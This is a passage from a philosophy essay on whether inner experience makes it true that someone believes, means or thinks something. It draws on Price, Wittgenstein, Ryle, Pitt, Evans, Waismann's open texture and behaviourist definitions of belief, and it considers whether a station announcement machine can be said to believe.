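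We can keep the third premise whether or not the copy hopes. The copy has the waiting man's experience, but also his brain and his readiness to act. It would jump up at a knock and look disappointed if the postman were there. Anyone who says that it hopes may be judging by this readiness, so the example can show at most that hope doesn't need a past, not that an experience alone is enough.

### Believing

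A man who sits down on a chair believes it will hold him, even if he never thinks that it might collapse. Wittgenstein contrasts this with holding fast to a belief about someone in spite of everything the person does, which may take a constant struggle and, unlike the first case, offers much to introspect.

The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price discussed such cases at length in his Gifford Lectures, which he gave at Aberdeen in 1960 and published in 1969. In the first lecture, *Introduction*, he describes a traditional view that he calls the Occurrence Analysis. It treats believing as a mental event that the believer could always notice if she took the trouble. Hume's account of belief as a lively idea is the best-known version. Defenders of the view said that a sleeper still believes something in a secondary sense, because she would have the experience of believing it if she considered the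 matter.

An example that Price takes from an earlier Oxford philosopher, John Cook Wilson, is a problem for this reply. A man walking behind someone who looks like his friend Tom hurries up, greets him familiarly, and finds that he is a stranger. "I thought you were my friend Tom," he says. The idea that this was Tom did come into his mind, so on the traditional view he should have felt the conviction that goes with belief. But he had weighed no evidence and considered no alternatives. In *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)*, another Gifford Lecture, Price says that this state is marked by the absence of doubt, and that it lacks a feeling of confidence too. Traditional theorists could therefore deny that the man gave his assent, but they would then need another name for the state that made him hurry to greet the stranger, which most people would call "belief".

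We can test the third premise with the reverse case, in which someone has the feeling without the belief. Martin's sister runs a restaurant, and she asks him whether he believes it will survive the winter. He considers the question, feels a surge of confidence, and says to himself that it will. Meanwhile, he is writing to a friend who had planned to lend her money, strongly advising against it because the friend would never get it back. When the restaurant closes in January, Martin is sorry but not surprised. He had the feeling and even said the words to himself, but it is at least doubtful that he believed the restaurant would survive.

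Saying that Martin believed in the restaurant for as long as the feeling lasted assumes that the feeling is enough. Beliefs can be brief, as in Price's example of a motorist who believes for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, then realises that it is a mirage. But the motorist would have braked during those two seconds, or at least expected a splash. Martin, by contrast, was writing the message while he had the feeling.

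Price would be careful about the verdict. In his Gifford Lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, he notes that people can say "I believe it" to themselves, as well as to others, when their actions show that they don't. But he also warns against relying too much on actions, because someone with a sincere belief may fail to act on it out of panic. In a further Gifford Lecture on *The Dispositional Analysis*, he adds that conscious assent is quite strong evidence of belief. It does not settle the question, because a person may be in a state that Price calls half-belief, in which some of what she does and feels points to the belief and some of it points the other way. Martin may be in this state. If he is, we can't say flatly that he believes in the restaurant or that he doesn't, whereas a sufficient condition for belief would have let us say that he does.

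Many mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, though nobody has proved it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks whether this belief consists in a feeling of certainty as one states or hears the conjecture. He replies that this would not interest us, and that he doesn't even know how far the proposition itself causes the feeling. The conjecture is short and neat, and perhaps such statements produce a pleasant sense of rightness in anybody. He suggests looking at where the belief takes the mathematician, for instance to a search for a proof, and at what that search consists in.

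Price develops this suggestion in his own account. He holds that to believe a proposition, and not merely entertain it, a person must also have a disposition that shows itself in many ways. Someone who believes that the bus will be crowded may set out early, dread the journey, feel surprised to find a seat, and infer that her friend will have to stand too. Several of these are private, and Price insists that the inner life matters. He says a slight feeling of surprise when it doesn't rain can reveal a belief just as well as carrying an umbrella can. But he argues that none of these happenings is the believing, because each could occur in someone who lacked the belief, and a believer could lack any one of them.

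### Meaning

Anna's brother says, "I must get to the bank before it shuts." His branch is near a river where he fished as a boy, and as he says "bank" he pictures grass and brown water. He still means the place that holds his money, and no one who knew about the picture would conclude otherwise. So a speaker can have a vivid mental picture without meaning what it shows.

Even if what counts is how he took the word, and not the picture, saying something silently to himself would not settle how he took it. If he said "the one with my money in it", we would still need to know what he meant by those words, because he could have run them through his head as the actor did. Wittgenstein says that when we remember having meant a certain man, a picture of him may well come to mind, but that the picture is like an illustration to a story, from which we could usually conclude nothing without knowing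 the story.

*Philosophical Investigations* argues that attention, like pictures, does not determine what a person means. A woman is in pain while someone next door is tuning a piano, and she says, "It'll soon stop." She may mean the pain or the tuning, and often she will have been attending to whichever she meant. But a person who is shamming pain can say "It'll get better soon" and mean the pain, though there is no pain to attend to. A person can also mean one thing while attending to another. If a doctor asks the woman about her toothache and she answers while listening with growing irritation to the same out-of-tune note, she can still mean the toothache. Wittgenstein points out that nobody says, "I didn't really mean my pain just now; my mind wasn't on it enough."

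These examples suggest a general argument. When the woman says later that she meant the pain, she implies that she would have given that answer if someone had asked her at the time. Wittgenstein notes that this is only a conditional claim, but still a claim about the past. No picture, feeling or series of silent words seems to guarantee what she would have answered. If meaning the pain does guarantee it, then none of those experiences can guarantee that she meant the pain. Wittgenstein may have had something like this in mind when he remarked that meaning is not a process that accompanies a word, because "no process could have the consequences of meaning".

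Meaning the pain doesn't strictly guarantee the right answer, which weakens the argument. The woman might have wanted to hide her toothache and said that she was talking about the piano. We can add that she would have given the right answer if she had been honest, but an honest answer here is one that says what she meant, so we have used the notion we were trying to explain. The argument does show that meaning something, unlike having a picture in mind, is closely tied to what a person is ready to say and do, but it doesn't explain exactly what the tie is.

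In the same part of the book, Wittgenstein says that even God could not have told which person we meant just by inspecting our minds. God could still find out, but he would have to look elsewhere as well. Suppose Anna is complaining about Peter, who has an identical twin called Paul. She has an image of Peter riding off on her bicycle. The image fits Paul just as well, and so does her annoyance. It is an image of Peter because Peter took the bicycle. If Paul had taken it and given his brother's name, everything in Anna's mind might have been the same, and we would have to ask whether she was complaining about Paul under the wrong name.

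The twins example is good evidence that experience doesn't determine which individual a person means. It is weaker evidence about thoughts that are about no particular individual, such as the thought that a square has four sides, because it is less obvious what could vary outside the mind while everything inside it stayed the same.

### Whether each thought has its own experience

Wittgenstein accepts that words can have a feel. He asks the reader to say "March" as an order and then as the name of a month, and he allows that someone with a sensitive ear may notice a difference. But he thinks that in ordinary talk we often have no such experience, and that we can understand without it. In his example, two people agree on a code in which "tower" means the bank. When one says, "Now go to the tower," the other understands and goes to the bank, though the word still feels strange to him in its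 new use.

Several later philosophers thought he had conceded too little. They hold that thinking has its own kind of experience, now called cognitive phenomenology, beyond images, inner speech and bodily feelings. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), compared two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks French and Jack knows only English. Both hear the same sounds, but their experiences are very different, and Strawson attributed the difference to Jacques's experience of understanding. Charles Siewert, in *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), used cases involving a single person, such as someone who reads a passage without taking it in and then rereads it with understanding.

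Hardly anyone denies that there is a difference in these cases, but critics have explained it in other ways. Jacques knows French, so he hears where one word stops and the next begins, and the broadcast sounds different to him. He may also picture the events in the news, or feel alarmed by them. To show that an experience of understanding is needed as well, Strawson would have to find two people who match in all these respects and differ only in what they understand. It is hard to see how anyone could check that they matched.

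David Pitt argued from self-knowledge instead, in *The Phenomenology of Cognition* (2004). His argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Normally we can tell, consciously and without inference, that we are thinking rather than, say, smelling something, that we are having this thought rather than that one, and which thought it is.
2. We could do this only if conscious thinking had a kind of experience that belonged to it alone, if each thought had an experience different from that of every other thought, and if this experience made it the thought that it is.
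3. Therefore each conscious thought has its own experience.

Hurlburt's volunteer Abigail could tell, without words or pictures, that she was wondering which vehicle Julio would drive. She seems to be the sort of person Pitt has in mind. If Pitt is right, nobody could have the experience of thinking that Julio will take the truck without having that thought, so the third premise of the main argument is false for one use of "think".

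In *On the Phenomenology of Thought* (2011), Joseph Levine replied to Pitt's second premise. He argued that we can know without inference that we are having a thought as long as a reliable process leads from the thought to that knowledge, and that the process need not involve an experience of the thought. A defender of Pitt can answer that this makes us too much like people with blindsight, who, because of brain damage, say they cannot see shapes but guess correctly about them. Abigail was not guessing, but it is not clear that she needed a special experience to avoid it. Her thought was conscious and she could say at once what it was, and Levine's account may be able to accommodate both facts.

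A Wittgensteinian would object earlier, to the idea that we identify our thoughts. We identify a face in a crowd by picking it out from others, and we can pick out the wrong one. Anna's brother does not look over the things he might have meant by "bank" and recognise one of them as his. *Philosophical Investigations* even says it is wrong to say "I know what I am thinking". Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, explains the reasoning behind similar remarks about pain: there is no knowledge where there could be no ignorance or error, just as nobody can win a game that nobody can lose. Most readers will find the conclusion that we don't know what we are thinking odd, and people do sometimes misdescribe their thoughts. But the objection does not depend on this claim about knowledge. Abigail can know what she was wondering without having recognised it by how it felt, just as she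 can know what she is about to say without first inspecting the sentence.

Neither reply refutes Pitt, so suppose he is right that a certain experience is sufficient for having the thought that the restaurant will survive. Martin's accountant may have exactly that thought while wondering whether it is true, and a rival may have it and dismiss it. An experience that all three share can't be what makes one of them a believer. In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson proposed that thinking that rabbits have tails is also a different experience from wondering whether they do. Even if the difference is as distinct as the taste of salt, it would mark only the moment of judging that rabbits have tails. People go on believing this for decades while hardly ever thinking of rabbits, and Martin's case shows that someone may have a feeling of assent without the rest of what makes up a belief.

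Pitt's view also doesn't explain what "thinking" means to someone who doesn't already know, because he can hardly describe the experience of thinking that Julio will take the truck except as what it is like to think so. That description may still be true, and if so, an experience does make it true that Abigail is having the thought. The main argument should therefore allow a possible exception for having a particular thought at a particular moment. The exception doesn't extend to believing or, if the case of the twins is sound, to meaning one person rather than another.

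### How we can say what we believe

If no experience makes it true that we believe something, it may seem strange that we can usually say what we believe at once and be right. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) argues against the obvious explanation, that we look inward and find the belief there. Ryle argued that a man can't observe his own rage coolly, because if he were cool he would not be in a rage, so what we call introspection is often memory. He held that we learn about ourselves in much the same ways as we learn about other people. This is plausible for vanity, which our friends tend to notice before we do, but much less so for Anna's belief that the shop shuts at six, since she can say what she believes without waiting to see whether she runs.

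Price noticed that his own view faced the same difficulty. If a belief is a disposition, the believer should have to find out about it as indirectly as anyone else. Yet he was sure that he believed geologists' claim that dry land once joined Britain to the Continent at the Straits of Dover, though he had never had occasion to act on this belief. In the Gifford Lectures, he asked whether he might simply know it by introspection, as the traditional theories had said, and added, "How very upsetting that would be!" He meant this mainly as an objection to people who reduce belief to a readiness to act. His broader disposition includes a tendency to assent inwardly when the question comes up, so he could notice the assent. But he had also said that assent is only strong evidence of belief, and most of us don't feel that we rely on evidence when we say what we believe.

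Gareth Evans offered a better answer in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). When asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as you would if asked whether there will be one. You think about governments and armies, not your own mind. Price, asked whether he believed in the land bridge, could have thought about the sea bed and what geologists say, concluded that there had been a bridge, and replied that he believed it. This fits with Wittgenstein's earlier remark that "by introspection" is usually not the answer to the question of how you know that you believe something. He grants that it makes sense to examine yourself over a question like "Do I really love her?", but then you call up memories and imagine situations and how you would feel in them, which is very different from inspecting a present feeling.

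Alex Byrne explains in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) why Evans's method works, even though the fact that dry land once joined Dover to Calais is no evidence about what someone believes. Someone who takes it that there was a land bridge, and concludes from this that she believes there was one, already believes it. Her statement about herself is therefore true even if there was no land bridge. This explains much of our authority about our own beliefs without appealing to an inner experience of believing.

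The method may end in a conscious judgement that we notice, but it is not clear why we would have to notice it before we can report it, as a defender of introspection might say we do. Someone who has just worked out that the train leaves at nine can say "It leaves at nine" without first observing herself reach the conclusion, and saying "I think it leaves at nine" doesn't seem to require an extra step.

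The method has limits, so avowals of belief carry authority but can be wrong. A person who has never wondered whether Venice has more bridges than Hamburg can think about it and reach an answer, but she is then reporting a belief she has just formed, and the method gives her no way to tell that it is new. Martin could think honestly about the restaurant, conclude that it would survive, and say he believed it, and the message to his friend would still count against his claim.

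The method doesn't carry over to meaning either. Anna's brother can't find out which bank he meant by considering facts about banks. When the woman with the toothache says that she was talking about the piano, Wittgenstein asks whether she is reporting a connection or making one, and suggests that we could say both. He also says that when someone confesses to having thought a certain thing, we don't judge the confession's truth as we would judge a description of a process, and that the person's truthfulness matters far more. This doesn't explain how a truthful person comes to have the right answer ready, among other things, but it does describe what we do. If Anna's brother says he meant the bank with his money in it, we take his word for it, though we might begin to doubt him if he set off with a fishing rod.

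## Knowing how to use a word without stating its conditions

Anna's brother has no trouble using the word "believe". He can say that Anna believes the shop shuts at six, or that their father stopped believing in ghosts when he moved house, and people who know the family would agree. But if we asked him to state the conditions under which someone believes something, he would probably give up.

The argument that no inner experience is enough relied partly on the claim that people cannot describe a feeling of believing well enough for anyone to identify it. A defender of introspection can reply that people can't describe most of what guides their use of words. English speakers end "cats" with an s-sound and "dogs" with a z-sound, depending on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the consonant before the ending. Few could state this rule, but they follow it even with new words. In 1958 Jean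 Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", and most of the children called two of these creatures "wugs", with a z-sound. Perhaps a feeling we can't describe guides us in the same way whenever we say "I believe".

This objection rests on the general claim that someone can know how to apply a word without being able to state the conditions for applying it. Wittgenstein and Ryle did much to spread this claim, and both opposed the idea that introspection shows us what mental words mean.

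### Competence without a definition

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games and ball games have in common, and tells us to look rather than assume there must be something. He finds overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family, but no feature that all games share. Chess has a winner, but a child who throws a ball against a wall doesn't win or lose. Chess and tennis both take skill, but very different skills. We explain the word by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. In his view, the examples, comparisons and doubtful cases we could give express everything we know about what a game is, so they aren't substitutes for a definition that we know but can't put into words.

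In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as, roughly, a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If he was right, Wittgenstein was wrong to think there is nothing all games have in common. But people used the word "game" perfectly well before 1978, so they did not need the definition to use it.

Wittgenstein also compares three things a person might know: the height of Mont Blanc in feet, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. It would be odd to know the height and be unable to say it, but it isn't odd to know how a clarinet sounds and be unable to describe the sound.

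Ryle gave a more general account in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, such as fish, argue or play chess. He argued that a skilled person need not consult a rule before acting. Some philosophers had assumed the opposite, which would mean that a cook must recite a recipe to herself before she can follow it. Ryle said that a witty man can make good jokes and recognise bad ones without a recipe for them, and that people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. He also argued that always requiring a rule first leads to a regress. Choosing a suitable rule and applying it sensibly can each be done well or badly, so if doing them well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin.

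Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended a version of the older view in 2001. They argued that a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of a certain way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She need not be able to describe it, and may only be able to show us by getting on the bicycle. Both sides can therefore accept that she has knowledge she can't put into words, though they disagree about what kind of knowledge it is.

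G. E. Moore had drawn a related distinction for whole statements. In *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925), he listed truisms he claimed to know with certainty, such as that the earth had existed for many years before his body was born. He thought everyone understands this statement, and that whether anyone can correctly analyse its meaning is an entirely different question. His list also included the truism that he had had many beliefs, some true and some false, and he did not think he had to analyse belief to be certain of it.

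Peter Geach made a similar point against Socrates. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting his own father for causing a man's death. Socrates rejects the example because he wants a general account. In a 1966 article quoted in Wolfsdorf (2004), Geach accused Socrates of wrongly assuming that anyone who knows he is applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it, and that it is no use looking for a term's meaning through examples. Geach answered that we know "heaps of things" even though we could not define the words we use to state them.

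Scholars disagree about whether this is fair to Plato. In *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, Prior replies that Plato used "know" in a more demanding sense, in which a person who claims to know something must be able to explain it. On this reading, Euthyphro could not know that his example of piety was genuine until he had a general account, but he could still use examples to look for one. That may clear Socrates of the charge. The stricter requirement doesn't apply to Anna's brother, because he claims to know what his sister believes only in the ordinary sense of "know".

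So the objection is right about competence. Speakers may have a condition for "believe" even if they can't state it. If the BBC's listeners thought that people had to define "think" before they could discuss whether machines think, they were asking for too much.

### How we could discover an unstated condition

The unstated condition need not be an inner experience. Linguists discovered the rule for English plurals by comparing words that take different endings, not by asking speakers to introspect more carefully. We can likewise compare uses of "believe" to test whether a feeling guides them. If one does, we should apply the word when we think the feeling is present and withhold it when we think the feeling is absent. But we say that Anna, while asleep, believes the shop shuts at six, and we hesitate to say that Martin believed his sister's restaurant would survive, despite his surge of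 confidence.

If speakers can apply "believe" correctly without a definition, they can also judge without one that it doesn't clearly apply to Martin. So anyone who accepts the objection can't dismiss these verdicts for coming from people who have no definition of belief. The objection therefore strengthens the argument from such cases.

A defender of introspection can limit the claim to cases where a speaker says what she herself believes now. Perhaps she relies on a feeling in those cases, even if she relies on other things when she says what sleeping people believe.

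### Recognising a belief as we recognise a clarinet

On this view, I recognise my believing as I recognise a clarinet, immediately and without being able to say how. In "Other Minds" (1946), collected in *Philosophical Papers* (1961), Austin observes that nearly everybody can recognise a surly look or the smell of tar, but few can describe them except as "surly" and "of tar". Some people can identify vintages of port but can say only that they tell by the taste. Austin finds this unsurprising, because we can recognise far more features than any language has words for.

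But Austin's experts can check their judgments. A drinker who names a port can look at the bottle. If the instrument usually turns out to be an oboe when a listener says "clarinet", she can't recognise a clarinet, however confident she feels. A person who claims to recognise her own believing needs a similar independent check.

Anna's later behaviour might provide a check on whether she has used "believe" correctly. Suppose she notices a feeling, says she believes the shop shuts at six, and then runs down the road at ten to six. Her running is some evidence that she does believe it. But it is evidence of a state that leads her to hurry, and the feeling is then at most a sign of that state, as a rumbling stomach is a sign of hunger. If we check this way, knowing how to use "believe" is also more like knowing how to use "game" than knowing how a clarinet sounds. We can say a good deal about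 believing by giving examples of what believers do and what would surprise them, whereas hardly anyone can say much about the sound of a clarinet.

Alternatively, the defender can say that nothing corresponds to the bottle, because the feeling is the belief and only Anna can tell whether she has it. Wittgenstein attacks this kind of claim in his remarks on private language.

### The diary and the memory reply

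Wittgenstein imagines that he wants to keep a diary about a certain sensation. He can't define it, and it has no natural expression, such as a groan or a grimace, that would show others when he has it. He concentrates on the sensation and writes "S" in a calendar, meaning to do so again each time it returns. Concentrating is supposed to ensure that he will remember the connection between the sign and the sensation correctly. But he has no criterion for whether he has remembered it correctly. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and he concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

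Suppose a woman writes "B" whenever she has what she takes to be the feeling of believing. She writes it on Monday and again on Thursday. She may have had the same feeling on both days, or it may only have seemed the same. If nothing she does and nothing in her circumstances bears on which is true, it is hard to see how the two cases would differ.

The main reply is that her memory may be a sufficient check, since she remembers Monday's feeling and finds that Thursday's is like it. Wittgenstein answers with the example of a man who is unsure when his train leaves and tries to check by picturing a page of the timetable. He argues that the pictured page can confirm the time only if we could check that the picture is correct. Otherwise the man is like someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true.

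Wittgenstein's comparison of checking one memory against another to buying a second copy of the same newspaper is a little unfair to memory. Copies of a newspaper all come from the same press, but a man may remember a train's departure time from having caught the train and also remember the timetable page from having read it. If the two memories agree, that is some evidence that he has the time right. A. J. Ayer made a more serious objection in 1954. Even if the man looks at the real timetable, he has to recognise the figures, and if he asks a clerk, he has to recognise the words he hears. Every check ends with somebody recognising something without checking it further. Ayer saw no reason why a diarist recording a private sensation should not simply recognise it.

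Ayer is right that checking has to stop somewhere, and Wittgenstein agrees that explanations come to an end. But defenders of Wittgenstein, among them Anthony Kenny, have replied that he was not complaining that memory is unreliable. If the man misreads the timetable, we know what his mistake is, even if nobody discovers it, but the diarist has not yet told us what would count as a mistake about "B". A good memory can't settle this, because we can't call her memory good until we know what counts as remembering "B" correctly.

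A defender of Ayer can answer that she would be mistaken if the two feelings were unlike, whether or not anyone could tell. This seems plausible for a stabbing pain and an itch. It is less clear for two faint feelings that have no connection with anything else, because any two experiences are alike in some ways and unlike in others, and she has not said which ways count. Philosophers still disagree about whether this difficulty is decisive, so the case against introspection should not rest on the diary alone.

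In another example from the same remarks, which does not depend on doubts about her memory, Wittgenstein supposes that whenever he has a particular sensation, an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can then tell that his blood pressure is rising without the instrument, which is useful. His reports about his blood pressure would be just as good even if he regularly misidentified the sensation.

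Imagine Anna always has a certain feeling when she says "I believe". Over twenty years it changes from a warmth in the chest to a tightness in the jaw, too slowly for her to notice. Her reports of her beliefs stay as reliable as before. She still hurries when she says she believes the shop is about to shut, and is still surprised to find it closed early. Nobody would say she had begun to misuse the word "believe" or no longer had beliefs. So whether she uses the word correctly doesn't depend on her feelings, even if she can recognise them perfectly.

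Wittgenstein's best-known example in these remarks extends the thought to a community in which everyone has a box that nobody else can look into. Each person claims to know what a beetle is only by looking in his own box. If these people have a use for the word "beetle", it can't be to name what is in the boxes, since each box might contain something different and some might be empty. Many philosophers reject this as a model for the word "pain", because how pain feels seems to be what makes it matter. Wittgenstein insists that he is not treating the sensation as nothing, though many readers have found this hard to reconcile with the beetle example. The model fits belief much better, because when we want to know whether a child believes that the ice is thin, we are hardly ever asking how the belief feels to her.

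All of this is compatible with something happening inside a person who remembers or believes something. Wittgenstein considers the objection that he denies this about remembering, and replies that he denies only that the picture of an inner process gives us a correct idea of how we use the word "remember".

### Where ordinary practice gives out

Ryle compared people who use mental words well to people who know their way around their own parish but can't draw a map of it. He added that they can use these words "anyhow inside familiar fields". Just as someone who finds her way by habit may be lost ten miles from her village, someone who can use a word without stating its conditions may not know whether it applies in an unfamiliar case.

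Wittgenstein illustrates this with a disappearing chair. Suppose I say "There is a chair" and go to fetch it, but it disappears. Perhaps it was an illusion. A few moments later I can see and touch it again, so perhaps its disappearance was the illusion. Then it seems to disappear again. We have no rules that tell us whether to call it a chair, and we don't miss them, because chairs don't behave like this.

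Friedrich Waismann, who had worked with Wittgenstein in Vienna, called this feature of words "open texture" in a 1945 paper. William Kneale suggested the English term for Waismann's German phrase, which meant the porosity of concepts, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. One of Waismann's examples is a cat that later grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and our past use of "cat" does not determine which.

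Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because people's heights shade into one another, and Shapiro and Roberts point out that we could remove the vagueness by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We can't close every gap in "cat" this way, because we don't know in advance what surprises to provide for. They quote a real example of such a surprise from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. "Mother" was not a vague word, but medicine now allows one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. A person who had always used "mother" faultlessly might be unable to say which of these women is the mother, and this would not show that she had learned the word badly.

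In "Other Minds", Austin imagines that we make sure a bird is a real goldfinch, and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thinks we would not know what to say, and would not say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. The case is harder than a mistaken identification because we need not have overlooked anything about the bird.

Ben-Yami (2025), who traces Waismann's idea back to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat example seems to mix the two. Waismann asks whether we can ever be absolutely certain that there is a cat next door, and also what we should say about a creature that grew to a gigantic size. More information would help someone who isn't sure what is next door, but it might not help someone who has watched the animal grow and still doesn't know what to call it. People who disagree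 about whether a machine believes something may be in either position, and they need to find out which to make progress.

### Whether agreement about people carries over to machines

Suppose Anna and her brother have agreed for thirty years about what the people they know believe. Then a machine at the station announces that the nine o'clock train is late. Anna says the machine believes the train is late, but her brother says it believes nothing. Their disagreement doesn't show that either of them was wrong about people before. The features we associate with belief usually occur together in humans, so Anna and her brother may never have had to decide whether something that gives correct information must also want things, or be embarrassed by its mistakes, to count as believing anything.

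Wittgenstein holds that people can communicate only if they agree in judgements as well as definitions. For example, we call something "measuring" partly because its results are fairly constant. Agreement in judgements helps explain how Anna and her brother understand each other when they talk about their father. It can't show which of them is right about the machine, because speakers don't yet have a settled practice of judging what machines believe.

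Her brother might appeal to another of Wittgenstein's remarks, that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can have sensations. An imagined opponent objects that in a fairy tale a pot can see and hear. "Certainly", Wittgenstein replies, "but it can also talk." The reply works because a talking pot already behaves a good deal like a human being. The station machine talks and does almost nothing else. Wittgenstein's remark is also about sensations, and even if we extend it to belief, we can't learn from it how much like a human being something has to behave.

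Anna and her brother can still make some progress. Austin says that a person who complains that the evidence is not enough must have some more or less definite lack in mind. If I say that a bird is a goldfinch because it has a red head, you can answer that woodpeckers have red heads too. But he thinks it is silly to keep saying "That's not enough" without being prepared to name anything missing. Similarly, he thinks people who ask whether something is real should say what else it might be, such as stuffed or painted. So if Anna's brother says that the machine doesn't really believe the train is late, she can ask what it is doing instead. He may answer that it plays a recording whenever a clerk presses a button. That is a factual claim, and if it is true, she will probably give way. If they agree about everything the machine does and how it does it, and he can name nothing missing except belief,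 they may be disagreeing only about the word. Anna, too, has to say what she is adding when she says that the machine believes the train is late and doesn't just announce it.

They can also argue from the cases on which they agree. Geach wrote that people who broadly agree about how a term applies can look for a criterion that fits this use. If Anna's brother proposes that only things that can move about have beliefs, she can remind him of their grandmother, who could not move after her stroke but still believed that her sister would visit. This is a good way to rule out bad criteria, but two criteria may fit everything they would say about human beings and still lead to different answers about the machine.

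Scientific findings might decide between them if "believe" works like a word for a natural kind. Shapiro and Roberts report that many philosophers think such words, "gold" for example, have no open texture of this sort, because they stand for whatever underlying nature the samples share. Waismann disagreed even about gold, and imagined a substance that passed all the chemical tests for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. If belief has an underlying nature, Anna and her brother may already have been committed to an answer about the machine without knowing it. But finding something that all human believers' brains share would not be enough to show this. Shapiro and Roberts note that we classify things differently for different purposes, so that tomatoes go with lettuce in recipes and with oranges in biology. We would also need a reason to think that people who use "believe" mean to pick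 out what those brains have in common, and most of them know nothing about it.

If neither our use of the word nor the facts settle whether it applies to machines, we can decide to extend it to them or to withhold it. We can also give it two senses, or coin new terms, as people did with "gestational mother". Hilary Putnam held that the case of robots calls for a decision. Wittgenstein, discussing a similar difficulty over names, advised us to say what we choose, so long as it doesn't prevent us from seeing the facts.

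Such a decision can be sensible without settling everything people wanted to know. English law treats the woman who carries a child as its mother, even if another woman supplied the egg. The registrar therefore knows whose name to record, but a doctor worried about an inherited disease still needs to ask about the other woman's family. If Anna and her brother agree to say that the station machine believes the train is late, they still have to find out whether it will correct the announcement if the train arrives on time.

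## Defining mental verbs by equivalent statements

If Anna and her brother had a definition of "believe", they could check whether the station machine met it instead of having to decide what to call the machine. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, several philosophers tried to write a definition of the form "S believes that p if and only if ...", where S is the believer and p is what S believes. The missing words should be equivalent to "S believes that p". Nobody had completed the definition by introspection, so these philosophers turned to behaviour.

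The completed sentence has to be true of everyone who believes that p and of nobody else. It also can't use "believes" or any word that we can explain only by using "believes". "Anna believes that p if and only if she is of the opinion that p" is true, but her brother would then ask whether the machine has opinions.

### Three grades of equivalence

In 1951 W. V. Quine compared creatures that have a heart with creatures that have kidneys. Suppose, as is nearly true, that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. "Has a heart" and "has a kidney" would then apply to the same creatures. They would still differ in meaning, because a student who has just seen an animal's heart can sensibly wonder whether the animal has a kidney. We can also imagine a creature that has a heart but cleans its blood without a kidney.

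Two expressions can apply to the same cases in every possible situation and still differ in meaning. A triangle on a flat surface has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but a child can understand both descriptions and still need a proof that they go together. "Vixen" and "female fox" are closer to having the same meaning, since anyone who doubted that vixens are female foxes would probably not have understood the word "vixen".

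Equivalence in fact is too weak to help Anna. Even if every believer so far has had a certain kind of brain, and everything with such a brain has believed something, we could not infer that a machine without one believes nothing, just as we could not infer from a dialysis patient's kidney failure that the patient has no heart.

It is less clear whether she needs sameness of meaning. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, separates the question of whether pains are brain states from that of how to analyse the concept of pain. I can know that I am in pain without knowing anything about my brain, but this doesn't show that pain is not a brain state. As with gold and its 79 protons, a condition could be what makes it true that someone believes something, even if nobody had ever meant that condition by "believe".

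### The paradox of analysis

In a 1942 essay on G. E. Moore, C. H. Langford raised a difficulty about sameness of meaning. If "brother" and "male sibling" have the same meaning, the analysis "A brother is a male sibling" seems to tell us no more than "A brother is a brother". If they differ in meaning, the analysis is false. So every analysis seems to be either uninformative or false. This is known as the paradox of analysis.

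A natural reply draws on Moore's own distinction between understanding a statement and being able to analyse it. English speakers learn something when a linguist states the rule they have always followed for plurals, and an analysis may likewise put into words what speakers could already do. The parts of "a male sibling" show how "brother" is related to other words, which "a brother" does not show. This explains how an analysis can inform someone who already uses the word correctly. But if two expressions with the same meaning can differ this much, we need a more precise account of sameness of meaning, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The alternative is to require only that the two expressions apply in the same possible situations. This produces no paradox, since such an equivalence can be informative, as it is when someone learns that equilateral triangles have equal angles.

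The paradox applies just as much to "brother" as to "believe", so it is no special reason to think that "believe" can't be defined. It does affect how we should judge proposed definitions. A definition can surprise people who use the word well and still be correct, so to reject one we need a case that it gets wrong.

### Belief as behaviour

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who thought that meaningful statements about the world must be publicly testable. In a 1932 paper, he proposed translating psychological sentences into sentences about bodies. For example, he translated "Mr A is excited" into a claim about a physical state of A's body, marked by a fast pulse, agitated movements and vehement answers to questions. He compared this claim with the claim that a wooden support is firm, which we can test by putting a load on the support.

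According to Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, logical behaviourists modelled such translations on mathematics. Whitehead and Russell had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets, and had shown in detail how to restate arithmetic as a theory of sets. Logical behaviourists hoped to restate talk about minds as talk about actual and possible behaviour. Putnam points out that nobody ever worked out even one such restatement, so it was never quite clear what their theory was.

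An excited person usually looks excited, but a person who believes that Vienna is in Austria doesn't look any particular way. In 1932 Richard Braithwaite, who led the BBC discussion twenty years later, proposed that to believe p is to be disposed to act as if p were true. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces the idea back through Frank Ramsey and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce to the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain. Ramsey had described a chicken that stops eating a kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that we might call this avoidance a belief that they are poisonous.

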